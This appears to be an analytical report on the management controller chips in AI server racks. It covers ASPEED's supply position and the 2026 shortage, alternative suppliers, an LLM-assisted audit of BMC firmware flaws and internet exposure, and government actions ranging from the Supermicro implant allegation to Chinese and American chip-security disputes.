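NVIDIA's *Hardware*, part of the DGX GB200 guide, lists the contents of a 72-GPU rack, most of which is 18 compute trays. Each tray has two main processors and four GPUs and runs its own operating system, so it is a complete server. It needs a BMC so that an administrator can restart it or reinstall its software while the other 17 trays keep working.

Each tray also has a Host Management Controller (HMC), a second management chip for the GPU boards. The HMC has no network port of its own, so administrators reach it through the BMC.

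NVIDIA's standard design adds two BlueField-3 network cards to each tray. Each card has its own processor and operating system and can handle network and storage work for the tray. It is effectively another small server, with its own BMC and management network port.

Nine more trays hold the switches that carry data between the GPUs. Each has a BMC and a processor that runs NVIDIA's switch operating system. NVIDIA explains in its manual for this BMC that some cloud companies require management to be separate from the software that controls the switch. Because the rack is liquid-cooled, the BMC also monitors for leaks and sends an alert over Redfish if it detects one. When an administrator updates the tray's firmware, the BMC passes the new version to a separate guard chip, which checks it before the update continues.

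The switch's processor and its BMC communicate over an internal USB network. NVIDIA's design requires a login on this network, whereas AMI's MegaRAC required no password on the same kind of link. The switch's operating system has its own account on the BMC and replaces the default password with one derived from a secret in the tray's security chip.

| Part | Number in the rack | Controllers in each | Total |
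|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray: main BMC | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Compute tray: HMC | 18 | 1 (assumed) | 18 |
| BlueField-3 network card | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| Switch tray | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Power shelf | 8 | Not listed | – |
| Management network switch | 2 | Not listed | – |

The listed controllers total 81, and 63 of them are on the management network. They do four different jobs and need different firmware, so an operator has to follow at least four sets of updates to keep one rack up to date.

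Power shelves, which convert the building's mains supply for the trays, often have BMCs too, though NVIDIA's guide doesn't specify what manages the ones in its racks. According to Quartr, ASPEED's investor slides list power and cooling management among the uses of its chips and name Delta and Liteon, two Taiwanese makers of power equipment, as partners.

### How many of them come from ASPEED

NVIDIA's two documents describe what the controllers do but don't name the company that makes the chips. However, the Linux kernel's board file for the BMC of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL platform lists the chip as an AST2600.

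The evidence for the other controllers is weaker. The Taipei Times describes ASPEED as a supplier of BMCs for servers with NVIDIA chips, but 71 is the number of BMCs in a rack, and ASPEED did not say that it supplies all of them. Server makers can also depart from NVIDIA's design. For example, GIGABYTE's module with an Axiado chip was meant for servers based on NVIDIA's designs. ASPEED clearly supplies some of the controllers in these racks, but its share is not public.

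### Why the counts range from 71 to 120

ASPEED has given two totals for the BMCs in an NVL72 rack, 71 in 2025 and up to 81 in its investor slides, according to Quartr. The table's total is 81 if each compute tray has one HMC. Leaving out the HMCs and adding one controller for each of the eight power shelves gives 71. ASPEED may have counted differently, but including different controllers could explain the gap.

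Buyers also change the design. Patel and colleagues expected most of them to leave out the BlueField-3 cards, with Oracle the only major exception. That would remove 36 controllers and leave 45. The actual reduction may be smaller because Amazon, Google and Microsoft planned to use their own network cards, which may also have management chips.

In 2024, few data centres could power and cool 72 GPUs in one rack, so Patel and colleagues expected most early buyers to spread them over two. Two racks need 18 switch trays instead of nine, which would raise the total number of controllers from 81 to 90.

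None of these variants reaches 120 per rack, the figure in a May 2026 headline about Nuvoton in DIGITIMES's *News tagged BMC*. The headline uses the word "rises", so the figure may be for a newer rack than the GB200. It may also include smaller management chips that ASPEED's totals leave out.

Such chips are becoming more common. In November 2024, ASPEED's chairman, Chris Lin, expected "mini BMCs" to make up a growing share of its business, according to 魏 of the Taiwanese financial site Anue. In June 2026 the company showed two "satellite management controllers", the AST1040 and the AST1840, according to iThome's *導入Caliptra 2.x安全架構，信驊於Computex 2026積極展現晶片級資安布局，PQC支援亦成焦點*. As designers add satellites, a rack can have more management chips without having more servers, which will make comparisons between suppliers' counts less meaningful.

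### What 100,000 GPUs need

A company that wants 100,000 GPUs at 72 to a rack needs 1,389 racks. The number of controllers depends on which count applies:

| Count used | Controllers per rack | Controllers in 1,389 racks |
|---|---|---|
| No BlueField-3 cards | 45 | 62,505 |
| ASPEED's count in 2025 | 71 | 98,619 |
| ASPEED's highest count | 81 | 112,509 |
| Figure in the Nuvoton headline | 120 | 166,680 |

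Even 112,509 chips would be a small order for ASPEED, equal to 2.5% of the 4.5 million server chips it expected to ship in 2016.

General servers still account for most of ASPEED's sales. According to the Taipei Times, Lin said AI servers brought in about 15% of revenue in 2024 and might bring in 20–25% in 2025. According to Quartr, ASPEED projects in its slides that demand for BMCs in AI servers will grow by 49.6% a year and overtake demand from general servers by 2030. ASPEED has an interest in a high forecast, but even this one implies that general servers will use most BMCs for several more years.

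### The shortage of 2026

Suppliers prioritized higher-margin AI orders, so the long waits for BMC chips in April 2026 mainly affected ordinary servers. TrendForce still expected AI server shipments to grow by about 28% that year, and expected some of the unmet server demand to carry over into 2027.

Demand for ordinary servers was growing too. At the Computex trade fair in June, Lin said AI agents had raised it beyond expectations, according to the Central News Agency. An AI agent runs programs, searches databases and calls other services, and much of that work happens on ordinary servers. An AI boom can therefore cause a shortage of BMCs even if AI racks need relatively few.

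By then, ASPEED was limited by supply rather than orders. It had added a packaging supplier, and the firms that package and test its chips had raised their prices early in the year. Chen said customers were already rushing to secure chips for 2027.

In August, ASPEED signed its first long-term supply agreements. IT之家's *保量不保价* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported that several large customers had signed for one or two years and that other negotiations were nearly complete. The agreements guarantee the number of chips but not the price, so the buyers must be more worried about shortages than about higher prices, which is understandable for such a cheap part. The customers also asked ASPEED to keep enough stock to protect them from trouble elsewhere in the supply chain.

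In September, as the bottlenecks eased, Lin said that orders for 2027 already exceeded ASPEED's expected revenue for all of 2026, which had never happened before. Han reported that he also expected stronger pricing from the fourth quarter. An October headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged ASPEED* still described supply, not demand, as the limit on growth, although ASPEED was evidently shipping far more than before. Its September revenue was NT$1.636 billion (about US$51 million), twice that of a year earlier and three times its monthly average for 2024.

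ASPEED was still preparing for shortages in December. According to DIGITIMES's *BMC需求勁揚 信驊卡位封測產能、提前備料* (2026), it had gone beyond booking capacity in advance and was working with suppliers on technology and capacity. It was securing packaging and testing capacity and buying materials early so that it could respond faster when orders changed.

### The companies behind ASPEED

As far as is publicly known, ASPEED depends on a single foundry, TSMC, for its main chips. TSMC makes the AST2600, according to the VGA Museum entry, and the Taipei Times reported that TSMC would make the AST2700 on a more advanced 12-nanometre process. ASPEED needs capacity on both processes during the transition between generations, and a shortage on each would affect different servers.

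A finished wafer then goes to packaging and testing firms, which cut it into chips and mount each one on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip to the server's much larger board. They seal the package and test it. DIGITIMES tagged its December report with ASE and Sigurd, two Taiwanese packaging and testing companies. The additional supplier that Lin mentioned in June gives ASPEED some protection if one packaging firm has a fire or a strike, but less if all of them are at full capacity.

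Substrates are also in short supply. Wang reports in *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026* that Taiwan's substrate makers expected supplies of T-glass, a glass fibre used in substrates, to fall 10–20% short of demand in 2026. The substrate under a BMC is simpler than the one under a GPU and may not need T-glass, but it could still run short if factories devote their lines and workers to more profitable products.

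ASPEED also competes with richer companies for this capacity. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD and NVIDIA have each invested in expanding their supply chains, prioritizing substrates, packaging and testing. ASPEED, with revenue of US$51 million in a good month, can't match that spending. It may not have to, because NVIDIA can't sell a complete rack without management chips and has good reason to help ASPEED get what it needs.

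### What an interruption would stop

If ASPEED's deliveries stopped, every installed server would keep running. Once server makers had used up their own stocks and then ASPEED's, they could not finish new machines designed for its chips. Owners of existing servers would also have trouble getting replacement boards.

A missing chip would do far more damage than its price suggests. Even at US$40 each, five times the rough estimate for 2016, 81 of ASPEED's chips would cost US$3,240, about a thousandth of the price of a US$3 million rack. But a compute tray cannot be finished without its BMC, so its four GPUs would sit idle. If a switch tray were missing, each of the rack's 72 GPUs would lose a ninth of its connections, because every GPU has a link to every switch.

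AI racks would probably be the last to suffer in a partial shortage, since suppliers favoured AI orders in 2026. No AI rack is publicly known to have been delayed for lack of a BMC. A complete stop in BMC supply is the greater risk, though how much it would matter depends on the cause. An earthquake or blockade that closed TSMC's main factories would also halt most production of AI processors, so extra BMCs would be of little use. But if the failure were limited to ASPEED, its packaging firms or TSMC's older production lines, GPUs would keep arriving and server makers could not finish the servers that use them.

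A stockpile of chips is the best protection against that kind of failure because it works immediately. BMC chips are small and cheap, so a cloud company could store a year's supply for very little compared with the cost of idle GPUs. A stockpile would not help if the chip design were flawed, since the stored chips would have the same flaw.

### The other suppliers

Nuvoton is the most practical alternative because it already makes BMCs in volume, including those in Dell's current servers. It expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, partly because of new cloud and start-up customers, according to Liu. Both companies can grow because demand exceeds supply, and some buyers may be adding Nuvoton as a second source rather than replacing ASPEED.

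Buying from both ASPEED and Nuvoton would give a buyer some protection against a design flaw in ASPEED's chips or a failure at the company. But both suppliers are Taiwanese, so an earthquake, a blockade or an order from Taiwan's government could affect them together. They may also compete for the same packaging capacity.

Axiado, whose chip is in GIGABYTE's module, is a California start-up, and there is little public evidence that it could supply hundreds of thousands of chips. Although Axiado is American, its supply chain may not be, so a buyer trying to reduce dependence on Taiwan would have to find out where its chips are made, packaged and tested.

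The Chinese company StarFive may offer another option. It showed its JH-B100 at Computex in June 2026, and IT之家's *赛昉展示全球首款 RISC-V 指令集 BMC 芯片昉 · 惊鸿-B100* (2026) described the chip as the first BMC based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. ASPEED's BMCs use Arm processors, so firmware suppliers would have to rebuild and retest their code for the JH-B100. The chip could make Chinese buyers less dependent on Taiwan and Arm, but many American buyers would probably consider a Chinese management chip a bigger risk than a shortage of Taiwanese ones.

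Large cloud companies can also commission their own BMC chips. Microsoft developed one with Nuvoton, which was preparing it for mass production in 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Microsoft gets more say over the design but still depends on Nuvoton to deliver the chip. Cloud companies have more freedom to choose a BMC in servers built around their own AI processors, where NVIDIA doesn't set the standard design. TrendForce expected such custom processors to be in about 27% of AI servers in 2026. Companies with that freedom may still choose ASPEED, as Meta did for its boards.

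### How long a change of chip takes

None of these alternatives would help much in the first months of an interruption. Once a server maker has chosen a BMC for a design, switching is hard, as IT之家 notes, because both the board and the firmware need rework.

ASPEED unveiled the AST2700 in June 2024 and planned to send samples to customers in 2025, according to 魏. If shipments rise rapidly in 2027, as Lin expects, customers staying with ASPEED will have taken about three years from the announcement, and about two from the first samples, to adopt the chip widely.

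Part of that time was spent finishing the AST2700, so a move to a chip already in production, such as Nuvoton's, should be quicker. A year or more is still a reasonable guess for a server maker that has never used the chip. The switch would be faster if the firmware vendor already supported the new chip, or if the BMC sat on a replaceable card. The one- and two-year supply agreements of August 2026 cover about the time a customer would need to switch, but they wouldn't help if the factory closed before making the chips.

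## August 2026: One audit of firmware from forty vendors

A second chip supplier would protect a buyer against some shortages. Whether it would also protect against break-ins depends on how many BMC flaws come from the chip. The best evidence so far is an audit that HD Moore presented at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026 and again at DEF CON a few days later. The audit covered both companies that use ASPEED's chips and companies that don't.

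### The monoculture argument

The worry about a common chip is a version of an older argument about software. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Dan Geer and six co-authors, argued that Microsoft's dominance of personal computers was a security risk. A worm that could break into one Windows machine could break into nearly all of them, so machines that ought to fail independently would fail at the same time. Critics call this uniformity a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop.

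Using two BMC designs instead of one can make it less likely that all of a company's servers are exposed at once, but more likely that some are. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 10% chance each year of turning out to have a flaw that lets strangers in. A company that uses one design in all its servers has a 10% chance of having them all exposed. If it splits them equally between two designs whose flaws are independent, that chance falls to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but there is an 18% chance that exactly half are exposed. The average share of exposed servers is 10% in both cases.

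This benefit shrinks if the flaws are not independent. Suppose 6 of the 10 percentage points come from something both designs share, such as a standard. The chance that all the servers are exposed is then about 6%, so adding the second design cuts the risk of total exposure by only about 40%, instead of 90%.

Defenders of common parts reply that more people study a widely used part, so they find its flaws sooner, and one fix serves everybody. A rare part may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for, and fewer people to repair them. On this view, ten BMC designs would be worse than one.

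### From 282 firmware versions to 123 findings

Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and analysed them with language models between 1 July and 2 August. The models processed 38 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, of which they generated 161 million. Nearly all the rest was material they reread.

For 33 of the vendors, ordinary tools could unpack at least one firmware version into a complete file system. Other software turned the programs' machine code back into something like source code, which the models searched for flaws. Moore's process then tried to refute each lead, ruled out most of them, and tested the rest in an emulator or on real hardware. Moore also scanned networks for devices that had the confirmed flaws. The real hardware was nine servers from two vendors, so for most vendors the evidence comes from reading code or from emulation.

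Moore gave eight of the models one module of HPE's firmware, in which he tracked 12 entries. All eight reported six of the entries, but only one model reported each of two others. Moore used agreement between models to filter out false alarms, and a strict version of that filter would also have thrown out real flaws.

Moore ended with 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, including nine he rated critical and 14 he rated high. He drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. The true number of flaws is probably higher, because 273 leads were still unresolved in mid-July.

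| Company | Confirmed findings | BMC chip in its main products |
|---|---|---|
| H3C | 12 | Not stated |
| Dell | 12 | Nuvoton |
| Lantronix | 11 | None: remote-console equipment |
| Eaton | 9 | None: power equipment |
| Huawei | 9 | HiSilicon |
| Supermicro | 9 | ASPEED |
| HPE | 8 | HPE's own |
| ASRock Rack | 5 | ASPEED |
| 23 others | 48 | Various |

At least 20 of the findings are therefore probably not about BMCs. Dell, Huawei and HPE, which don't use ASPEED's chips in their main lines, have 29 findings between them. This shows that using another chip does not keep a server free of flaws. The counts can't be used to compare the companies, because Moore did not publish how many firmware versions he examined from each one or how much time he spent on them. Dell may have more findings than ASRock Rack only because he examined its firmware more closely.

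Most of the 123 findings are useful only to an attacker who has already logged in. The most serious exceptions are four chains of flaws in three vendors' firmware that give an attacker administrator rights without any credential.

### How many devices were open

Moore scanned the public internet and also used an anonymised sample of companies' internal networks. The scanner's probes read from a device without changing it, so the figures count devices that appeared open to takeover, not actual takeovers. Moore gives more than one total for the public scan, and the table uses the one from which he calculated his headline percentages.

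| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Of these, BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open without a credential through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a credential once the new flaws are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The public total includes console servers, power equipment and decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers. In a slightly larger count of the same scan, 27,796 of 126,151 hosts were decoys. If the public total includes about as many, the share of real devices open to takeover rose from about 2.5% to 29.5%. The internal sample had no decoys and was almost entirely BMCs, so its figures describe BMCs better.

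With the decoys removed, public devices did better than internal ones on known flaws and about the same once the new flaws were included. This makes sense because owners are more likely to fix a known flaw on a machine that strangers can reach, but nobody could have acted on flaws that Moore had not yet found.

The size of the increase depends on what counts as open. At DEF CON, Moore also counted devices with default or weak passwords, and the share of open devices rose from 8% to 21% on the public internet and from 12% to 30% internally. The 21% is lower than the final public figure from Black Hat despite the wider definition, so the two talks evidently counted somewhat differently. In both, the new flaws at least doubled the share of open devices.

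*Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that a few of these devices control servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs, and that their web logins have no password.

A small number of firmware products probably account for most of the increase. Moore's scanner checks for new login flaws in HPE's, OpenBMC's and Supermicro's firmware. This supports Geer's argument, since a few mistakes exposed tens of thousands of machines. But HPE's firmware runs on HPE's own chip and OpenBMC runs on chips from several companies, so the exposed machines had mainly code in common.

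### What the common chip contributed

ASPEED's dominance meant the search took less work. Moore booted six shipped firmware images from four vendors on one emulated AST2600 board and found two ways to bypass a login. An attacker could save effort in the same way, because tools built to study one company's AST2600 firmware will partly work on another's.

This advantage extends beyond ASPEED's chips. Moore also ran Dell's iDRAC10 firmware on an emulated Nuvoton board. With some substitute parts, the emulation did about 90% of what the real hardware does.

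HPE's older iLO 4 was much harder to study. It doesn't run Linux, it would not start in an emulator, and standard tools misread its layout. Moore had to rebuild its memory map by hand, and 14 of 24 analysis runs exhausted memory but reported success. He still found a flaw that let him run code on a real iLO 4 without logging in. The whole project, including the work on iLO 4, took about a month.

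Language models may further reduce the security advantage of using a less common product. Unpacking and analysing firmware used only 5% of the project's tokens, while scanning networks and measuring exposure used half. If reading another vendor's code takes so few tokens, attackers have less reason to concentrate on the most common product.

Reaching the host's memory from the BMC was also harder for an intruder on the ASPEED chip. Moore called this trivial on HPE's controllers, where a driver on the host provides the access, but he had not finished the work on ASPEED's chips.

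One of Moore's claims does concern ASPEED's silicon. In his Black Hat slides, he says the AST2400 and AST2500 leave the factory with their debug bridges on. In his DEF CON slides, he adds the AST2600 and warns that an intruder can later undo some of the protections that firmware sets. Stanley says the bridges start closed from revision A3, so the two accounts are consistent only if Moore tested an earlier revision. Moore doesn't say which revision he tested.

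The audit was a poor test of the chip itself. Moore's models read firmware, which would not reveal a mistake in a circuit or in the AST2600's private ROM. The small number of silicon flaws he found is therefore only weak evidence that ASPEED's chips are sound. Insurance against a flaw like the one in 2019 is still a good reason to buy a second chip.

### The same mistakes on different chips

The clearest evidence against blaming the chip is that three separate codebases contained the same mistake. When an administrator logs in through IPMI, the client and the BMC agree on how to encrypt their messages and detect changes to them. Each later message carries a mark showing whether it has that protection. The three programs applied the agreed checks only to messages marked as protected, but the sender writes the mark, so a sender could avoid the checks by marking a message as unprotected. AMI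 made a similar mistake in MegaRAC, where the login relied on a header that the sender could write.

Moore doesn't name the three vendors. HPE may be one, since all eight language models reported that iLO 4 failed to enforce this protection on every message. If so, the mistake occurred on a different chip and operating system from those in most servers.

The same mistake had different consequences in the three codebases. In one, an attacker could exploit it without seeing the administrator's traffic, because the firmware also numbered its sessions predictably. In the other two, the attacker had to be on the network path between the administrator and the BMC. Differences in the surrounding code therefore gave some protection, which is a modest point in favour of diversity.

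The IPMI standard is only partly responsible. It caused the password-guessing flaw, which 61,817 (85%) of the 72,996 devices that answered IPMI in the internal sample still had. Moore leaves this flaw out of his takeover figures because the attacker still has to guess the password. No standard required programmers to write firmware that agrees on protection and then ignores the agreement, but the design of the message made that mistake easy, and several teams made it.

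Vendors' own additions to the IPMI standard also resemble each other. Six vendors let ordinary users send the same group of commands, which reach control registers in the host's AMD processor. The six are unlikely to have chosen the same low privilege level independently. Copied code or a common supplier is more plausible, but Moore doesn't trace the origin.

A company with its own chip can also create a monoculture within its own products by giving many units the same secret. Huawei shipped a management card with a HiSilicon chip and a default network-management key that gives full administrator rights. Resetting the password doesn't remove the key. Dell used one provisioning key from iDRAC7 through iDRAC10, although Moore rates that as a low risk.

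OpenBMC may become the most important shared code. Moore says it "appears to be the future" and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C among the companies that build on it, along with the largest cloud companies. As they adopt it, servers with different chips could come to share more code.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the flaws in different BMC designs are clearly not independent. The audit can't show how strongly they are connected, because Moore doesn't sort his findings by chip or by cause. His method probably also understates the connection, because it missed known flaws in the open-source components that vendors bundle with their firmware, where unrelated products are likely to share a flaw. Reading the code turned up no flaws of this type, but an outside set of tools found nine candidate flaws, seven of which were.

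Moore makes six recommendations to operators, none of which involves buying a different chip. He advises them to turn off IPMI where possible and use only Redfish, to disable the standard command channel between host and BMC, and to give every device its own username and password. The others are to put each BMC on its own network segment and use a dedicated management port. Redfish also needs protection from outsiders, because it answered on about twice as many public hosts as IPMI did, and Moore found flaws in the Redfish and web programs too, including one that gives an attacker root without a login.

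### Scrutiny and repair since August

IPMI counts against the claim that common parts get more scrutiny. Dan Farmer, an independent researcher, published its main weaknesses in 2013, when most makers' servers already included it. When runZero advertised Moore's talk, it said no research since Farmer's had revisited the protocol itself. Moore's history lists one exception, a flaw that Google's researchers found in OpenBMC's IPMI program in 2021. Either way, researchers did very little work over those 13 years on the login code that almost every server shared. They found many other BMC flaws, but mostly in particular vendors' products.

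The claim about quicker repair also has problems. Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years*, which reposts a 2024 Ars Technica report, describes a flaw in an open-source package used in server hardware from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. The flaw can reveal information that an attacker could use to get past other defences, and some of the affected hardware will never get a fix. In Moore's audit, 45 of the initial 620 leads were vulnerabilities that were already public. Some of those may have been in old firmware that the vendor had since replaced, so the number doesn't measure how many flaws remained unrepaired.

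It is too early to judge how well vendors are fixing the new flaws. Kerner described them on 10 August as largely unpatched, which is normal when researchers have only just told vendors. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected products: OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC, Supermicro's IPMI firmware, HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC, H3C's HDM, and products from Fujitsu and from Raritan, which makes power equipment. It gives no corrected version numbers, but advises owners to follow the vendors' notices and restrict access to the BMC until they can patch. Moore omitted a session on the types of flaw from his DEF CON slides to give vendors time.

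On 15 September, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges. Eight days later, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*, by runZero researcher todb (2026), described a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware that gives an attacker root access. The project had found the flaw during the audit, but it already had a CVE number from 2024.

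OpenBMC will be the better test of whether a shared component gets fixed faster. Its developers can fix the shared code once, where anyone can check the change. The companies that build on OpenBMC would still have to pass the fix on, as AMI's customers had to in 2025.

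## 2018 to 2026: How governments have judged servers by their management chips

Anyone with the same firmware can check for the flaws Moore reported, but governments have often had less evidence than that. They have based some actions on a documented flaw, and others on what a component might be able to do or where its maker is based. The accusation that drew the most attention came from journalists, who said they were describing a secret US investigation.

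### The alleged implants on Supermicro boards

On 4 October 2018, Robertson and Riley (2018) reported in Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* that testers had found a tiny chip on Supermicro motherboards that wasn't part of the boards' design. The motherboards were in servers that Supermicro had assembled for Elemental Technologies, a video-compression company that Amazon was considering buying in 2015. Elemental's servers were in US Defense Department data centres and on Navy warships. According to the story, Amazon told the US authorities about the chip, and investigators concluded that someone had inserted such chips at subcontractors' factories in China.

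The BMC was central to the alleged attack. The implant was supposedly connected to the BMC, changed parts of the operating system on their way to the host's processor, and made the server contact outside computers for more code. *Modchips of the State*, a technical review of the claims, highlights the story's claim that this connection gave access even to machines that had crashed or were switched off. That detail fits how a BMC works, since it runs on standby power.

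An implant placed between the BMC and its flash memory could also have altered the firmware as the BMC read it. ASPEED's chips of that period did not check the firmware's signature in hardware, so they would not have detected the change.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and Apple published a rebuttal on its website. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018, Supermicro said an outside firm had examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

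Two of the experts named in the story also distanced themselves from it. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* quotes one of them, the hardware specialist Joe Grand. He had commented more than a year earlier on how hard such implants are to find, and he had seen no proof of this attack. He also pointed out that the implants' traffic to outside computers would have been visible, and nobody seemed to have found any. The other expert, Joe Fitzpatrick, said the attack as Bloomberg presented it did not make sense.

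The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the attack was plausible but didn't believe it had happened. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. The first argument is stronger now, because many groups took their own servers apart after the story and, eight years later, nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

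The allegation therefore remains unproven. Even if true, it would not implicate the company that designed the BMC chip, because the story blamed factories that assembled the boards. Supermicro was moving from Nuvoton's chips to ASPEED's in those years, so the affected servers could have had either company's chip. A buyer who changed BMC suppliers but kept the same board factory would have been no safer.

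### Orders that accuse no supplier

The US government's main order on server management, CISA's *BOD 23-02* (2023), issued on 13 June, restricts how federal civilian agencies connect management interfaces to the public internet. It covers routers, firewalls and several other kinds of device, as well as "out of band server management interfaces" such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC. Under the order, an agency that discovers an exposed interface has 14 days to take it off the public internet or put it behind a system that controls access to it. The NSA and CISA issued non-binding guidance on protecting BMCs in the same week.

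CISA based the directive on a known weakness in how operators set up their networks. It applies to BMCs from any country and with any chip, and the two products it names are American and don't use ASPEED's chips. It does not bind the armed forces, private companies or cloud providers acting on their own account, so it doesn't cover most AI servers.

Security Affairs reported that, after the directive, researchers still found several remote-management devices on federal networks exposed to the internet, including Lantronix console servers, which give access to other machines' serial consoles. The 14-day deadline runs from the discovery of each device, so these exposures don't prove that an agency broke the order. The deadline has no effect on devices an agency doesn't know it has connected.

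Governments have also responded to particular flaws. On 25 April 2025, two days after Asus announced its patches for the MegaRAC login flaw, the UAE Cyber Security Council listed the corrected firmware for four Asus boards in *Critical Vulnerability in ASUS Servers* (2025) and asked recipients to pass the warning to their subsidiaries. The warning names AMI as the source of the faulty code and HPE, Lenovo and ASRock among the affected makers. In June, CISA listed the same flaw as exploited. Any administrator could check these warnings against a server's firmware version, but no one could check Bloomberg's allegation that way.

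### China's case against Intel

On 16 October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a security review of all Intel products sold in the country. TrendForce's *China Cyberspace Security Association Urges Probe into Intel's Security Flaws* (2024) says the association was founded in 2016 with government approval and has large internet companies and research institutions among its members. The association is not a regulator. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Stocks Jump as Intel Comes Under Fire for Security Weaknesses* says the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would carry out any review.

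One of the association's four complaints was that Intel used remote management as a cover for monitoring its customers. In the full text, which the Shanghai news site Kankanews published, the association says that Intel designed IPMI with HP and others, supposedly to monitor the health of servers. It then lists what a BMC lets a remote user do, such as reinstalling the operating system, and cites flaws.

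The flaws the association cites are real. One of them, CVE-2019-11181, was in the BMC firmware for Intel's own server boards. The association also examined the last firmware for Intel's M10JNPSB board, released on 13 December 2022, and found a version of the web server lighttpd from 12 March 2014, almost nine years older. Independent research supports the general complaint. Binarly (2024) refers to the company's investigation of an old lighttpd bug that remained in AMI's BMC code, including in products from Intel and Lenovo.

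Neither the functions nor the flaws show that Intel monitored anyone. Operators buy BMCs for the functions on the association's list, so every BMC has them, including Huawei's. Old code is evidence of poor maintenance. If it were grounds for a review, Lenovo's servers would need one too, because Binarly found the lighttpd bug in them. The association doesn't criticise Lenovo, which is a Chinese company.

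The association made a separate accusation of backdoors about Intel's Management Engine, a small processor in Intel's chips for both PCs and servers that is distinct from the BMC. In 2017, Russian researchers found an undocumented setting, named after an NSA programme, that turns most of the engine off. The association argued that the NSA could use this setting to protect its own computers while everyone else's remained exposed. The setting doesn't show that the NSA had a way into other computers, because an agency that just wanted to remove a risky component from its own machines would have asked for the same thing.

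Much of the rest of the text is about Intel's politics. It objects to Intel taking subsidies from the US government, telling suppliers to avoid labour and goods from Xinjiang, and halting supplies to Huawei and ZTE. It also says Intel had about 91% of China's market for x86 servers in 2022. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) compares the proposed review to the reviews of the ride-hailing company Didi and the American memory maker Micron, and describes those reviews as instruments of political pressure. That reading is convincing, because much of the complaint would remain even if Intel fixed every flaw it lists.

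### The H20 summons

China offered even less technical evidence for its next complaint. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI processor designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no test results and identified no flaw.

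NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and its slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." has since become part of the American debate. The regulator's suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had introduced a bill on tracking chips that May. But a proposal to add a function to future chips is poor evidence that chips already on sale have it.

The summons concerned the GPU, not the BMC, even though the BMC in an H20 server can already shut the machine down remotely. The buyer's administrator normally controls that function, but the regulator was worried about one that only NVIDIA or the US government could use. To rule out such a function in the server, an inspector would have to examine the BMC's chip and firmware as well as the GPU.

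### China's own chips and firmware

China had domestic BMC chips, such as HiSilicon's, before either complaint. Loongson, which designs processors with its own instruction set, also has a BMC based on its 2K series. Its developers submitted Linux drivers for the chip in 2025. With StarFive's RISC-V chip, Chinese server makers have at least three domestic designs, though there are no good public figures for how many servers use the Loongson and StarFive chips.

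Investors expected Loongson to gain from the dispute with Intel. Its shares rose 9.1% after the association's call, according to Yicai Global. Loongson's main business is processors, so the rise is weak evidence of demand for its BMC.

China's BMC firmware overlaps more with the rest of the world's than its BMC chips do. Huawei has its own BMC firmware and backs openUBMC, an open-source project that other server makers can adapt. According to Moore, H3C builds on OpenBMC, as American cloud companies do, so a flaw in OpenBMC could also affect Chinese servers. Domestic firmware has flaws too, as Moore found in Huawei's and H3C's products.

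Chinese procurement rules favour domestic processors much more clearly than domestic BMCs. In December 2023, the finance and industry ministries issued standards for government purchases of computers and servers, which steer agencies towards components that have passed a state security evaluation. The evaluation centre's first list, published the same month, included 18 processors, among them designs from Huawei and the state-backed Phytium. It also covered operating systems and databases but had no category for BMC chips.

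The rules may still affect the BMC indirectly, because an agency that chooses Huawei's processor will often get a Huawei board with a HiSilicon BMC. A server with another approved processor could use an ASPEED chip and still satisfy the list. Individual buyers, such as banks and telephone companies, can go further and require in their tenders and contracts that every chip on the board be Chinese.

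Chinese makers have bought from ASPEED, but the known IEIT Systems and Lenovo boards use the older AST2500, so they are weak evidence of what the two companies order now. Both probably still buy ASPEED's chips, because they sell many servers outside the Chinese government market and switching takes a lot of work. Neither publishes a list of the BMC chips in its current products.

### American proposals to locate AI chips

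The bill behind the H20 summons was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to catch smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them.

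The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several mechanisms that would qualify. The last column of the table covers whether a BMC would have a part in each.

| Mechanism | What it relies on | Role for the BMC |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Inspectors | None needed, though its records could help with a count |
| Periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips | The company's word and records | None needed |
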